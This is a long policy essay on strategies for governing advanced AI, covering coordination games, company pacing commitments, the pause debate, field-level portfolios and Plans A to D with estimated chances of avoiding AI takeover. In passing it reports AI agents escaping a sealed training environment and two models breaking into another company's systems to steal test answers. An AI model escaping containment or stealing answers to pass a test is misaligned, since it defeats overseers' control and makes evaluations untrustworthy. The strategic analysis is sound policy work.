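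Other differences might help. Leaders who believed that a superintelligence might escape their control could have a selfish reason not to build one. Stalin never had that reason with the bomb, because he did not have to worry that it would escape his control. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe also judged that the great powers were less directly opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union had been. However, Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and the world may have to act on AI before it sees a comparable demonstration of the dangers.

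Waiting could also be riskier with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads bring it little advantage, which helped make deterrence fairly stable. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A state that tried to contain a rival's AI programme while waiting for the rival to change might therefore never reach the stalemate that containment came to depend on. Convergence Analysis mentions that AI might offset this risk by helping to block attacks, which nuclear weapons can only deter.

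## What committing to one clear endgame does for mobilisation and coordination

When planners publicly commit to one endgame, other people learn what they want and may change their own plans. The Baruch Plan failed, but it gave ten governments a definite proposal to vote for. So far, both charges have treated a strategy mainly as one planner's bet under uncertainty, and the earlier table of strategies and scenarios leaves out this effect on other people. It is one of the better reasons to bet on a single endgame.

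### Focal points and a coordination game

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but people expected others to think of that one. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

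A well-known endgame can do the same for groups that want to work together. Suppose five groups each choose between a joint campaign for a treaty and a separate project of their own. The campaign is worth 10 to each group that joins if at least four do, and nothing otherwise. A separate project is always worth 3.

A group that joins needs at least three of the other four to join as well. If each of them joins independently with probability p, joining is worth

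10 × [4p³(1 − p) + p⁴].

This is about 1.8 at p = 0.4, so a sensible group stays out, and about 8.2 at p = 0.8, so it joins. The break-even point is just under 0.5. A public plan that raises everyone's expectations from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore makes joining the right choice for all five groups, even though the treaty itself is no better.

The game has two stable outcomes, one in which every group joins and one in which every group works separately. In either case, no group gains by switching alone. All the groups would prefer the first outcome, but they can stay in the second indefinitely because each correctly expects the others to stay there.

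Groups need to agree on a specific design as well as the general aim. Suppose all five groups are certain to join a campaign, but there are two equally good treaty designs and each group picks one at random. The chance that at least three of the other four pick a given group's design is 5 in 16, so joining is worth only 3.1, barely more than working alone. If one design is famous enough for everyone to expect the others to pick it, joining is worth 10.

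A clear plan makes it easier for people to act together, but this helps only if the plan is good enough. The figure of 10 assumes that the treaty works once four groups have joined. If the treaty's world model has only a 20 per cent chance of being right, full membership has an expected value of 2 for each group, which is less than each would get by working separately.

### Believable commitments

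One group can raise the others' expectations by committing first, if the others believe the commitment. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But agreeing with an essay is easy. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them.

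Both companies have since given something up. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a sealed-off training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". These sacrifices are small, but they are better evidence of intent than a social media post.

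Groups can also make conditional promises. Suppose a group in the game promises to join only if at least three others do, and otherwise keeps its separate project. At p = 0.4, this is worth about 4.3, compared with 1.8 for joining outright and 3 for staying out. The promise never leaves a group worse off than a separate project would, so a group can make it without much confidence that the others will join. But each group has to be able to see whether the others have actually joined, and still have its own project available if they haven't.

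Whether any of this works for AI companies depends on whether they are in a true prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so it would keep racing even if it were sure that the others would slow down. Changing expectations is then useless without enforcement. If each company would prefer to slow down once it knew its rivals were doing the same, a shared plan and a way to check compliance could be enough. The companies say that competition stops them from slowing down, but this is true in both cases, so it doesn't show which one they are in. Amodei evidently doesn't want to rely on goodwill. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling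 us plainly* (2026) quotes his view that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance.

### A yardstick, and a plan for a crisis

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, says Daniel Kokotajlo gave him several reasons for publishing such an ambitious plan. The one he remembers best is that it should serve as a "floor". When a politician proposes banning data centres, weakening safety rules to compete with China or retraining workers, Alexander wants voters to ask whether that politician has any vision of where it all ends up, and whether it is as good as Plan A. If not, he wants them to consider demanding something better.

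This is a useful test for anyone who claims to have a complete answer. It undervalues partial measures, since a retraining programme can be worth having even though it would never end the danger from AI. It is also easy to misuse. Plan A assumes wise American leaders, so comparing it with what a rival proposal would achieve under real politicians makes the rival look worse than it is. A fair comparison would assume the same quality of government for both.

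A clear goal gives critics a way to judge whether a proposed delay is long enough, which a general wish for "safer" development does not. Olle Häggström, for example, thinks developers need to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks a 14-day wait amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If the delays simply add up, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months.

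Alexander also argues, following Milton Friedman, that a plan should be ready before a crisis comes. Events in the summer of 2026 tested this on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Soon afterwards, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called reports of such behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

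The MIRI treaty and Plan A were both public by then, but "pacing", the least specific of the available ideas, was the one that caught on. The companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and VandeHei and Allen report that there were still no new laws by the start of December. Having a ready-made plan was evidently not enough to get it adopted. But the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it is weak evidence about which plans frightened governments would adopt in a real emergency.

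### A campaign with a single demand

The campaign against landmines is a more encouraging example. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew into a coalition of more than a thousand. Its members' work ranged from clearing mines to fitting artificial limbs, but they shared one demand, a ban on anti-personnel mines with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes.

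In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a treaty banning landmines. That gave the campaign a deadline as well as a goal. During the negotiations the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received that year's Nobel Peace Prize. More than 160 states eventually joined, and members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines.

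Because the demand was simple, campaigners in different countries could ask for the same thing without negotiating a common platform, and everyone could see that the American exception departed from it. But the demand also kept out the United States, Russia and China, none of which has ever joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the treaty in 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

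A landmine ban does a great deal of good even if some countries don't join, because every mine that a member doesn't lay is one fewer that could injure someone. A halt to AI development is closer to the coordination game, in which a campaign with too few members achieves nothing. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, a hundred other signatures would hardly reduce the danger. The landmine campaign is therefore good evidence that a single demand can mobilise many organisations and governments quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can bring in the powers whose consent a halt requires. It is also only one success, and many campaigns with equally simple demands have failed.

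### Appeals about advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

Recent appeals about AI show a similar trade-off. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of the opposition to a rush towards superintelligence, meaning that people know about the opposition and know that everyone else does too. This would raise p in the coordination game.

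"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, asked for much less. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter asks the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing AI development, but does not ask any company to slow down now. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to an "option to buy time".

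Two proposals came out on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace development as a whole. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

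| Appeal | Who joined | What they want | How definite the end state is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | More than 71,000 people, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Bannon | A ban on developing superintelligence | Fairly definite, with two conditions for lifting the ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,200 AI company employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | None |
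| Amodei's legislation | Amodei; Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed his September essay | Checks on developers and a slower pace | None, since it governs speed and not the destination |
| OpenAI's limits | Altman and Brockman | Shared capability limits with safeguards at each step | Partly definite: people stay in control, but there is no first limit |

The most definite appeal has the most signatures and the widest political range, so a clear endgame doesn't necessarily produce a small coalition. However, it may lose the people who would have to carry it out. Amodei signed the letter but rejects a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the letter's signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They could sign because the letter left open whether anyone would ever use the tools.

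That openness also makes the signatures harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments signatories published alongside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines mainly wants to raise awareness that coordination is necessary, and would like the companies to design the mechanisms before the government steps in. Someone deciding whether to join a slowdown learns from the letter that many insiders are worried, but not what they would agree to.

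The Statement on Superintelligence has a milder form of the same problem. Its two conditions specify when a ban should end, but not who would enforce it or how an inspector would recognise superintelligence. The MIRI treaty specifies many of these details, and some people who signed the statement would surely reject them. The November proposals resemble the game with two designs because both companies want shared limits, but Amodei would slow development mainly through a waiting period and OpenAI mainly through a ceiling on capability. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

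### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Supporters of a halt sometimes argue that it is worth demanding even if governments will never agree to it, because it makes milder regulation look reasonable. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total.

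Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, they saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, although the description of the moderate group had not changed. A radical agenda did not produce this effect.

An AI halt is a drastic demand, but its supporters mostly pursue it through open letters, lawful protests and draft treaties. The experiments therefore give them little reason to expect that the demand alone will help moderates. The experiments also measured people's attitudes immediately after they read a description, and a senator who has to vote on a bill faces very different pressures.

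### The dispute over pause advocacy

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on reviewing AI products before release, but also on job losses, electricity prices, union labour and local vetoes over data centres. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". Even some people who want a treaty against superintelligence dislike it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a ban in one country would not slow China, and could set back the political movement that might eventually win a treaty.

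In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, makes the fullest case against campaigning for a pause. Leicht addresses people who care mainly about catastrophic risk and argues that this concern should lead them to oppose such a campaign.

He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this industry, the one that replaced it might be harder to govern.

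He argues that a pause appeals to the populist left and right, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Moderates can therefore show they are sensible by condemning the idea, as some Democrats did within hours of the bill's introduction. If the coalition won, groups worried about jobs or electricity prices would have more influence over the details than groups worried about extinction.

Leicht expects the result to be a domestic moratorium without a treaty. Politicians with an election coming will choose a ban at home, which is quick and popular with its supporters, over a treaty that takes years. Money, chips and researchers would then move to other countries. Leicht thinks this partial success would be worse than nothing, although in many areas of policy a partial success is still progress. For the same reason, he doubts the radical flank argument. A watered-down pause may increase the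 danger, whereas a climate activist can welcome almost any measure that cuts emissions. Leicht also sees no moderates offering a gentler version of the same idea.

He would rather begin with transparency and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and use what the auditors find to design narrow regulations.

Defenders of a pause have answered most of these points. They say a pause is meant to buy time to make AI safer, not to restart the industry from scratch. They add that Leicht's list of lucky circumstances omits that nobody has solved alignment, and that competition between several companies also drives the race. They expect the national security establishment to resist a one-sided pause, which would push a president to veto it or negotiate an international one. They also find Leicht's scenario oddly narrow, since it requires people worried about extinction to be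 influential enough to make a pause popular but too weak to affect its terms. They ask what happens under his plan if the auditors conclude that only a global pause would be safe.

Leicht has conceded that he needed to explain more fully his picture of a pause as a fresh start. He still thinks investors would abandon today's industry after a pause, while governments and companies that now know advanced AI is possible would look for other ways to build it. He considers the prediction about the security establishment far too specific to rely on, and finds it quite plausible that campaigners could popularise a movement without being able to steer it.

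Both sides think that a lasting pause needs a treaty, and Amodei likewise warned in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. They disagree about whether campaigning for a pause makes the treaty or the bad substitute more likely. The Sanders bill is evidence for Leicht's view that the slogan can attract unrelated demands. But his critics are right that his own plan leaves undecided what to do if narrow regulation isn't enough.

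Events since he wrote have weakened one of his claims. The companies' pacing proposals look much like a gentler version of a pause, offered by people who share some of the same fears. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the one Sanders has pushed for. That would be a radical flank effect. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes his change of mind to the Hugging Face incident and the growing role of AI in building its successors. We can't tell from this one episode how much the campaigners contributed.

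Modest demands can also fail. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed even though its rules were fairly light and applied only to very large or expensive models.

### The cost of changing course

A public commitment is useful because other people rely on it, but that reliance also makes abandoning it harmful. In the coordination game, the campaign survives if one of its five members leaves. If a second leaves, the campaign fails and the other three drop from 10 points to zero, having given up projects worth 3 points each. The members therefore have good reason to make leaving difficult, even though one of them may later discover that the treaty rests on a mistake.

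The reasons for slowing down can change quickly. Amodei writes that pausing made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A movement that had permanently committed in 2023 to supporting or opposing a pause could not have acted on such an argument.

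According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's team asked Alexander to stress that Plan A is provisional, and that they would recommend going slower or faster if their calculations changed. This honesty makes the plan less useful as a focal point, since potential partners can't be sure that the team will still support it in five years. The Statement on Superintelligence instead includes the conditions for lifting the ban in the demand itself. Supporters can then change course when those conditions hold without breaking their word, although they would still have to agree on what counts as scientific consensus. Neither condition covers the opposite case, in which the ban is failing and its supporters need a different plan.

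## Spreading bets across a whole field

An organisation that has publicly committed to one endgame will find it hard to change course. A field can avoid this problem with a field-level portfolio, which spreads the whole community's effort across several endgames while letting each member specialise in one.

*Foundational Beliefs* argues for such a portfolio because the best strategy depends on events that nobody in the field controls. A treaty to pause AI might be a great option in peacetime, but unrealistic if the United States and China are at war. Nationalising AI companies might be feasible if the president's party controls Congress, but not if Congress and the president are in conflict. Tougher transparency rules would help in many futures, while ways of verifying a pause would be vital in some and useless in others. The post doesn't cover how much effort each strategy should get, or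 what to do when one strategy undermines another.

### How scientists divide their labour

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. If they all use X-rays for that reason, but only model-building would have worked, they never find the structure.

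In Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people n who work on it, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling p:

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how fast the method responds to extra people. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. If N people are available and the ceilings are p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on the first method is

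n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceilings are 50 and 30 per cent and k is 0.05. A community of 100 should put 55 people on the better method and 45 on the other, which gives it a 74 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent if everyone used the better method. But a community of ten is too small to benefit from diversifying. It should put everyone on the better method, because each person adds more there than they would on the other.

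Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If each of two methods needs at least the whole workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the more promising one. Campaigns for a treaty may well be like this.

A community that ought to split between two methods may fail to, because each member sensibly prefers the better one. Kitcher points out that ambition can help. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, some chemists will leave the crowded method for one with fewer competitors. In the example, 66 prize-seekers would end up on the better method and 34 on the other, giving a 73 per cent chance of success, almost as good as the best possible split. More high-minded chemists could also divide themselves well, but some would have to work on a method that they and their colleagues considered inferior.

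AI researchers don't have to work on the outcome they think most likely. A researcher can think a halt is unlikely and still design inspections for one because too few others are doing it. Geology benefited from a few people's continued work on an unpopular theory. In the 1920s and 1930s physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

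### Giving up too early, or too late

Kitcher's chemists know each method's odds of success. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations in which scientists have to learn those odds by trying the methods. In each round, every scientist picks whichever of two methods looks better so far, tries it 1,000 times and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. One method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent.

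Zollman ran the simulations for 10,000 rounds with different patterns of communication. Scientists in a ring, who each saw the results of only two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all saw everyone's results. When everyone saw the same misleading early results, everyone dropped the better method, and nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

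Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because the researcher had used a stain that doesn't show them well. Most scientists then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about thirty years later, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Stubbornness could also keep scientists from abandoning the better method too soon. When Zollman gave the simulated scientists very strong initial opinions, those who saw everyone's results did best. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree before the simulation ended. A community therefore does best if it stays divided for a while and then converges.

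However, in 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that the advantage of poor communication largely disappears when the learning problem is easier, for instance when one method is clearly better. Zollman's scientists also get 10,000 rounds, while governments may get only one attempt at a halt. Still, people learn about an endgame mainly by working on it. If everyone stops developing inspection technology after a few failed prototypes, nobody will find out whether the next one would have worked.

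### Why shares are a poor model

People who recommend a portfolio for AI often have finance in mind. In standard portfolio theory, an investor wants a high average return and little variation around it. Holding two shares with the same expected return is better than holding one, because good luck with one may offset bad luck with the other without lowering the expected return.

The logic of financial diversification doesn't carry over easily to AI endgames. The world gets one outcome, so a plan that rescues humanity in some scenarios doesn't compensate anyone in the others. Two working endgames are also hardly better than one, so returns don't add up as they do in a portfolio. And work on one endgame can ruin another, whereas holding one company's shares doesn't usually damage another company. The aim is to maximise the chance that at least one approach succeeds, and spreading effort can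 raise or lower that chance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that putting all the effort into one endgame gives a 40 per cent chance of lasting safety, and that splitting it equally between two gives each a 25 per cent chance. The table shows what happens under different assumptions.

| How the effort is spent | Chance for each endgame | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All on one endgame | 40% | 40% |
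| Half on each, independent | 25% | 44% |
| Half on each, and both succeed or fail together | 25% | 25% |
| Half on each, and they never succeed in the same scenario | 25% | 50% |
| Half on each, independent, but each hampers the other | 20% | 36% |

Splitting helps in the second row because of diminishing returns, which mean that half the effort gives more than half the chance of success. Without them, each endgame would have a 20 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 36 per cent even if neither hampered the other. Putting all the effort into one would give 40 per cent. An investor who splits money between two equally good shares doesn't lose any expected return.

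A small amount of interference can reverse the result. If the endgames are independent, splitting beats concentrating only if each keeps at least about a 22.5 per cent chance of success, which means losing no more than about 2.5 percentage points each. The best partner for an existing plan is one that works when the plan's conditions fail, as *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* also advises. A treaty and a domestic law that need the same senators' support are a worse pair than they look, because losing those senators would sink both.

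The arithmetic also assumes that a failed approach does no harm. Suppose each half-funded approach has a 25 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that cancels out anything the other achieves. The chance that at least one succeeds and neither causes a catastrophe is 0.9² − 0.65², or about 39 per cent. Concentrating on one endgame would be slightly better, at 40 per cent, and adding a third or fourth approach of the same kind would add more ways to cause a catastrophe. A field should therefore be far more willing to add a research project that might fail harmlessly than a pivotal act that might cause a catastrophe.

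### Endgames that get in each other's way

Racing for a lead and negotiating a halt are probably the clearest case of two endgames that hamper each other. A government that tries to dominate its rivals loses the trust it would need for a treaty. Negotiators may have to offer to give up the lead that others in the race are trying to extend.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes "Plan B", a story in *AI 2040* in which the US government merges the leading AI companies' work into one project under the president and sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. Other countries ask how they can check that the US is keeping its promises, but it won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The US and China move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president's advisers think the only options are to hand control to AI systems or escalate towards war. The story is fiction,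 but sabotage would plausibly make an inspection agreement much harder to reach.

A halt also conflicts with releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Governments can stop new training runs, but they can't recall copies people already have, so each release makes a future halt less effective.

Other pairs are more compatible. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to a moratorium than on its own. Vaccines, air filters and secure software would be useful during a halt and would remain if it collapsed. The two strategies conflict only when the defences need AI systems above the moratorium's limit, as some of the best cyber defences might.

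Plan A and a complete halt both need governments to locate chips and inspect data centres, so they overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt, which he believes has a chance of working. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, says the plan would still help if governments carried it out only partly or not very well. If both are right, someone who favours a halt has a reason to help build Plan A's inspection system, even while arguing that the plan would let AI advance too far.

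Groups can also hamper each other even when they agree about the endgame. Two campaigns may compete for the same donors and few experts, and a scandal at one can discredit the other. In *The Flood*, Leicht points out that no single organisation or political action committee can cover the whole political portfolio, so each must bet on part of it. He doesn't blame them for this, but he wonders whether politicians who care about AI safety and disagree with its best-known advocates on other questions will still speak up if they expect a scolding and an attack advertisement. A large, visible bet can make the field's politics narrower than its list of organisations suggests.

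### Barbells

A field could also divide its effort by risk. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, recommends that investors put perhaps 85 to 90 per cent of their money into extremely safe assets, such as US Treasury bills, and the rest into very speculative ones. He calls this a barbell strategy. He distrusts medium-risk assets because investors often misjudge how risky they are. An investor with 90 per cent in Treasury bills can lose at most about a tenth of the portfolio, and may gain a great deal if one of the speculative bets pays off.

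The strategy depends on the safe end being safe, but AI planners have nothing as safe as a Treasury bill. *Foundational Beliefs* says that no feasible plan avoids a significant risk of extinction. Carrying on as before is dangerous if alignment is hard, while a halt can collapse or miss a secret project. Better cybersecurity and more government expertise add little risk of their own, but they may leave most of the existing risk in place.

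The cap on losses disappears too. A speculative investment can lose only the money invested, but a long shot that causes a catastrophe would also destroy what the rest of the field had achieved. Suppose a field puts 90 per cent of its effort into sensible precautions that lower the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 25 per cent. It puts the other 10 per cent into a long shot with a 4 per cent chance of removing the danger completely, which brings the risk down to 24 per cent. But if the long shot also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the total risk is 25.5 per cent, which is higher than it would have been with the precautions alone.

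A modified barbell still makes some sense. Most of the resources would go to measures that are unlikely to make anything worse, and the rest to long shots that can fail without hurting anyone else, such as a radically different approach to alignment or a draft treaty that nobody expects governments to sign. This version lacks Taleb's guarantee, and it gives planners no good reason to avoid the middle, because a moderately costly measure such as compulsory outside testing could easily do more good than anything at either end.

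### Bomb material and vaccines

Two American crash programmes show that diversification can work very well. In May 1942, scientific leaders advising the US government could not tell which of five routes to material for an atomic bomb would succeed, so they recommended pursuing all five. Three routes enriched uranium, by centrifuge, gaseous diffusion or electromagnetic separation, and two used different types of reactor to make plutonium.

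The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge within months and built full-scale plants for three of the routes. By the end of 1945, it had spent about $512 million on gaseous diffusion, $478 million on electromagnetic separation and $390 million on the plutonium works at Hanford, of its roughly $1.9 billion total. It added a small thermal diffusion plant in 1944 for about $16 million. Engineers eventually ran the uranium plants in sequence, with each one enriching material from the one before. The uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb and the plutonium into the Nagasaki bomb.

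The project needed a second fallback. In mid-1944 its scientists concluded that plutonium from Hanford would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They switched to implosion, a harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, backed six candidate vaccines against Covid-19. Two used messenger RNA, two used viral vectors and two used proteins. The programme had a budget of roughly $18 billion and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. US regulators authorised both messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020, one viral-vector vaccine in February 2021 and one protein vaccine in July 2022. They never authorised the other two.

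If each of the six candidates had had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been 88 per cent. But their chances were not independent, because all six trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein, and would probably have failed together if that had been the wrong target.

Both programmes tried several ways to reach a single goal. The plants competed for engineers and materials, but a working reactor did not prevent uranium enrichment, and one company's vaccine did not stop another's from working. The sponsors could also measure success by testing how enriched the uranium was or by giving the vaccine to tens of thousands of volunteers. Each programme had one sponsor with enough money and authority to start several projects and stop those that were failing.

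People also disagreed about the goal during the pandemic. Some wanted to suppress the virus, and others wanted to let it spread among healthy people until enough of them were immune. No city could do both at once. Choosing between an AI race and a halt is more like that dispute than like choosing between vaccines. The two programmes are therefore good evidence for funding several inspection technologies or alignment methods, but poor evidence for backing incompatible endgames.

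### A company's portfolio

AI developers have used portfolios too. In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* set out a "portfolio approach" based on three levels of alignment difficulty. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods would be largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, alignment would take a lot of scientific and engineering work, and Anthropic thought it could help most there. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment would be practically impossible, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and raise the alarm so the world could stop dangerous development.

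Anthropic diversified its research within a single strategy. In all three scenarios, it planned to build some of the world's most capable models, partly because it thought safety researchers needed to study them. If the pessimistic scenario is true, Anthropic's work for that scenario would have to help stop a race that building those models had added to.

Since then, researchers at Anthropic have put more thought into what to do if alignment remains unsolved. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on the company's alignment blog, proposes making it a top priority to catch and fix misaligned models, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic's chief executive also now wants laws to slow the whole industry, although nobody has shown that alignment is impossible. In 2023 the company had described its call to stop mainly as a response to the pessimistic scenario. Its current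 position is closer to a hedge across all three scenarios.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

In October 2025 Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans by the political will available. His scheme is useful for a field-level portfolio because each plan is for a different situation. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, later used the same letters for similar but not identical plans. The table combines his 2025 definitions with estimates that Hamamoto reports from *AI 2040*.

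| Plan | Political will in Greenblatt's 2025 version | Closest plan in *AI 2040* | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enough for a strong international agreement and perhaps ten years of slower progress | Verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US government treats a longer lead as a top security priority, which buys 1 to 3 years | Sabotage of Chinese projects | 50% | 8–15% |
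| C | The leading company will spend most of a lead of 2 to 9 months on safety | Leading company spends part of its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | The company does little, but 10 to 30 employees get about 3% of its computing power for safety | Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

One author, Eli Lifland, made the takeover estimates. He assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029 and says he is very unsure of the exact figures. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors. These odds exclude some other outcomes, including a halt and a slowdown through American regulation alone.

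All five think that Plan D, which they like least of the four, is the most likely. Anyone deciding where to work therefore faces a choice between making a better plan more likely and making Plan D safer. By Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall chance of a takeover by about 0.47 points. He gives Plan D a 25 per cent chance of happening, so raising the chance of avoiding a takeover under it from 25 to 27 per cent would lower the overall chance of a takeover by 0.5 points. These gains are nearly equal, so a diplomat could reasonably work on the first and an engineer on the second.

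Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, while Greenblatt gives it 55 per cent. If people who wrote a plan together can disagree this much about how bad Plan D is, a field that put everyone on one side of the question would be gambling heavily on whose judgement is right.

Only one level of political will can prevail at a time, so work on the four plans prepares for different situations rather than giving four independent chances of success. Most preparation for one plan is compatible with preparation for the others. Techniques for controlling a misaligned AI are useful under every plan, and someone can develop them inside a racing company while others negotiate a treaty. But those techniques might reassure executives who would otherwise have slowed down, and people who lobby for sabotage under Plan B could destroy the trust that Plan A needs.

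### Who could steer

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns every scientist to a method. Nobody has that position in AI. Companies and governments control most of the money, chips and talent, and most of those resources go into making AI more capable. Charities and research institutes allocate only the small remainder. They should probably choose their work based on what the whole world is already doing, rather than balance their own efforts evenly. A new group that joins the race to build more capable AI adds little diversity to the field, even if it looks unusual among safety organisations.

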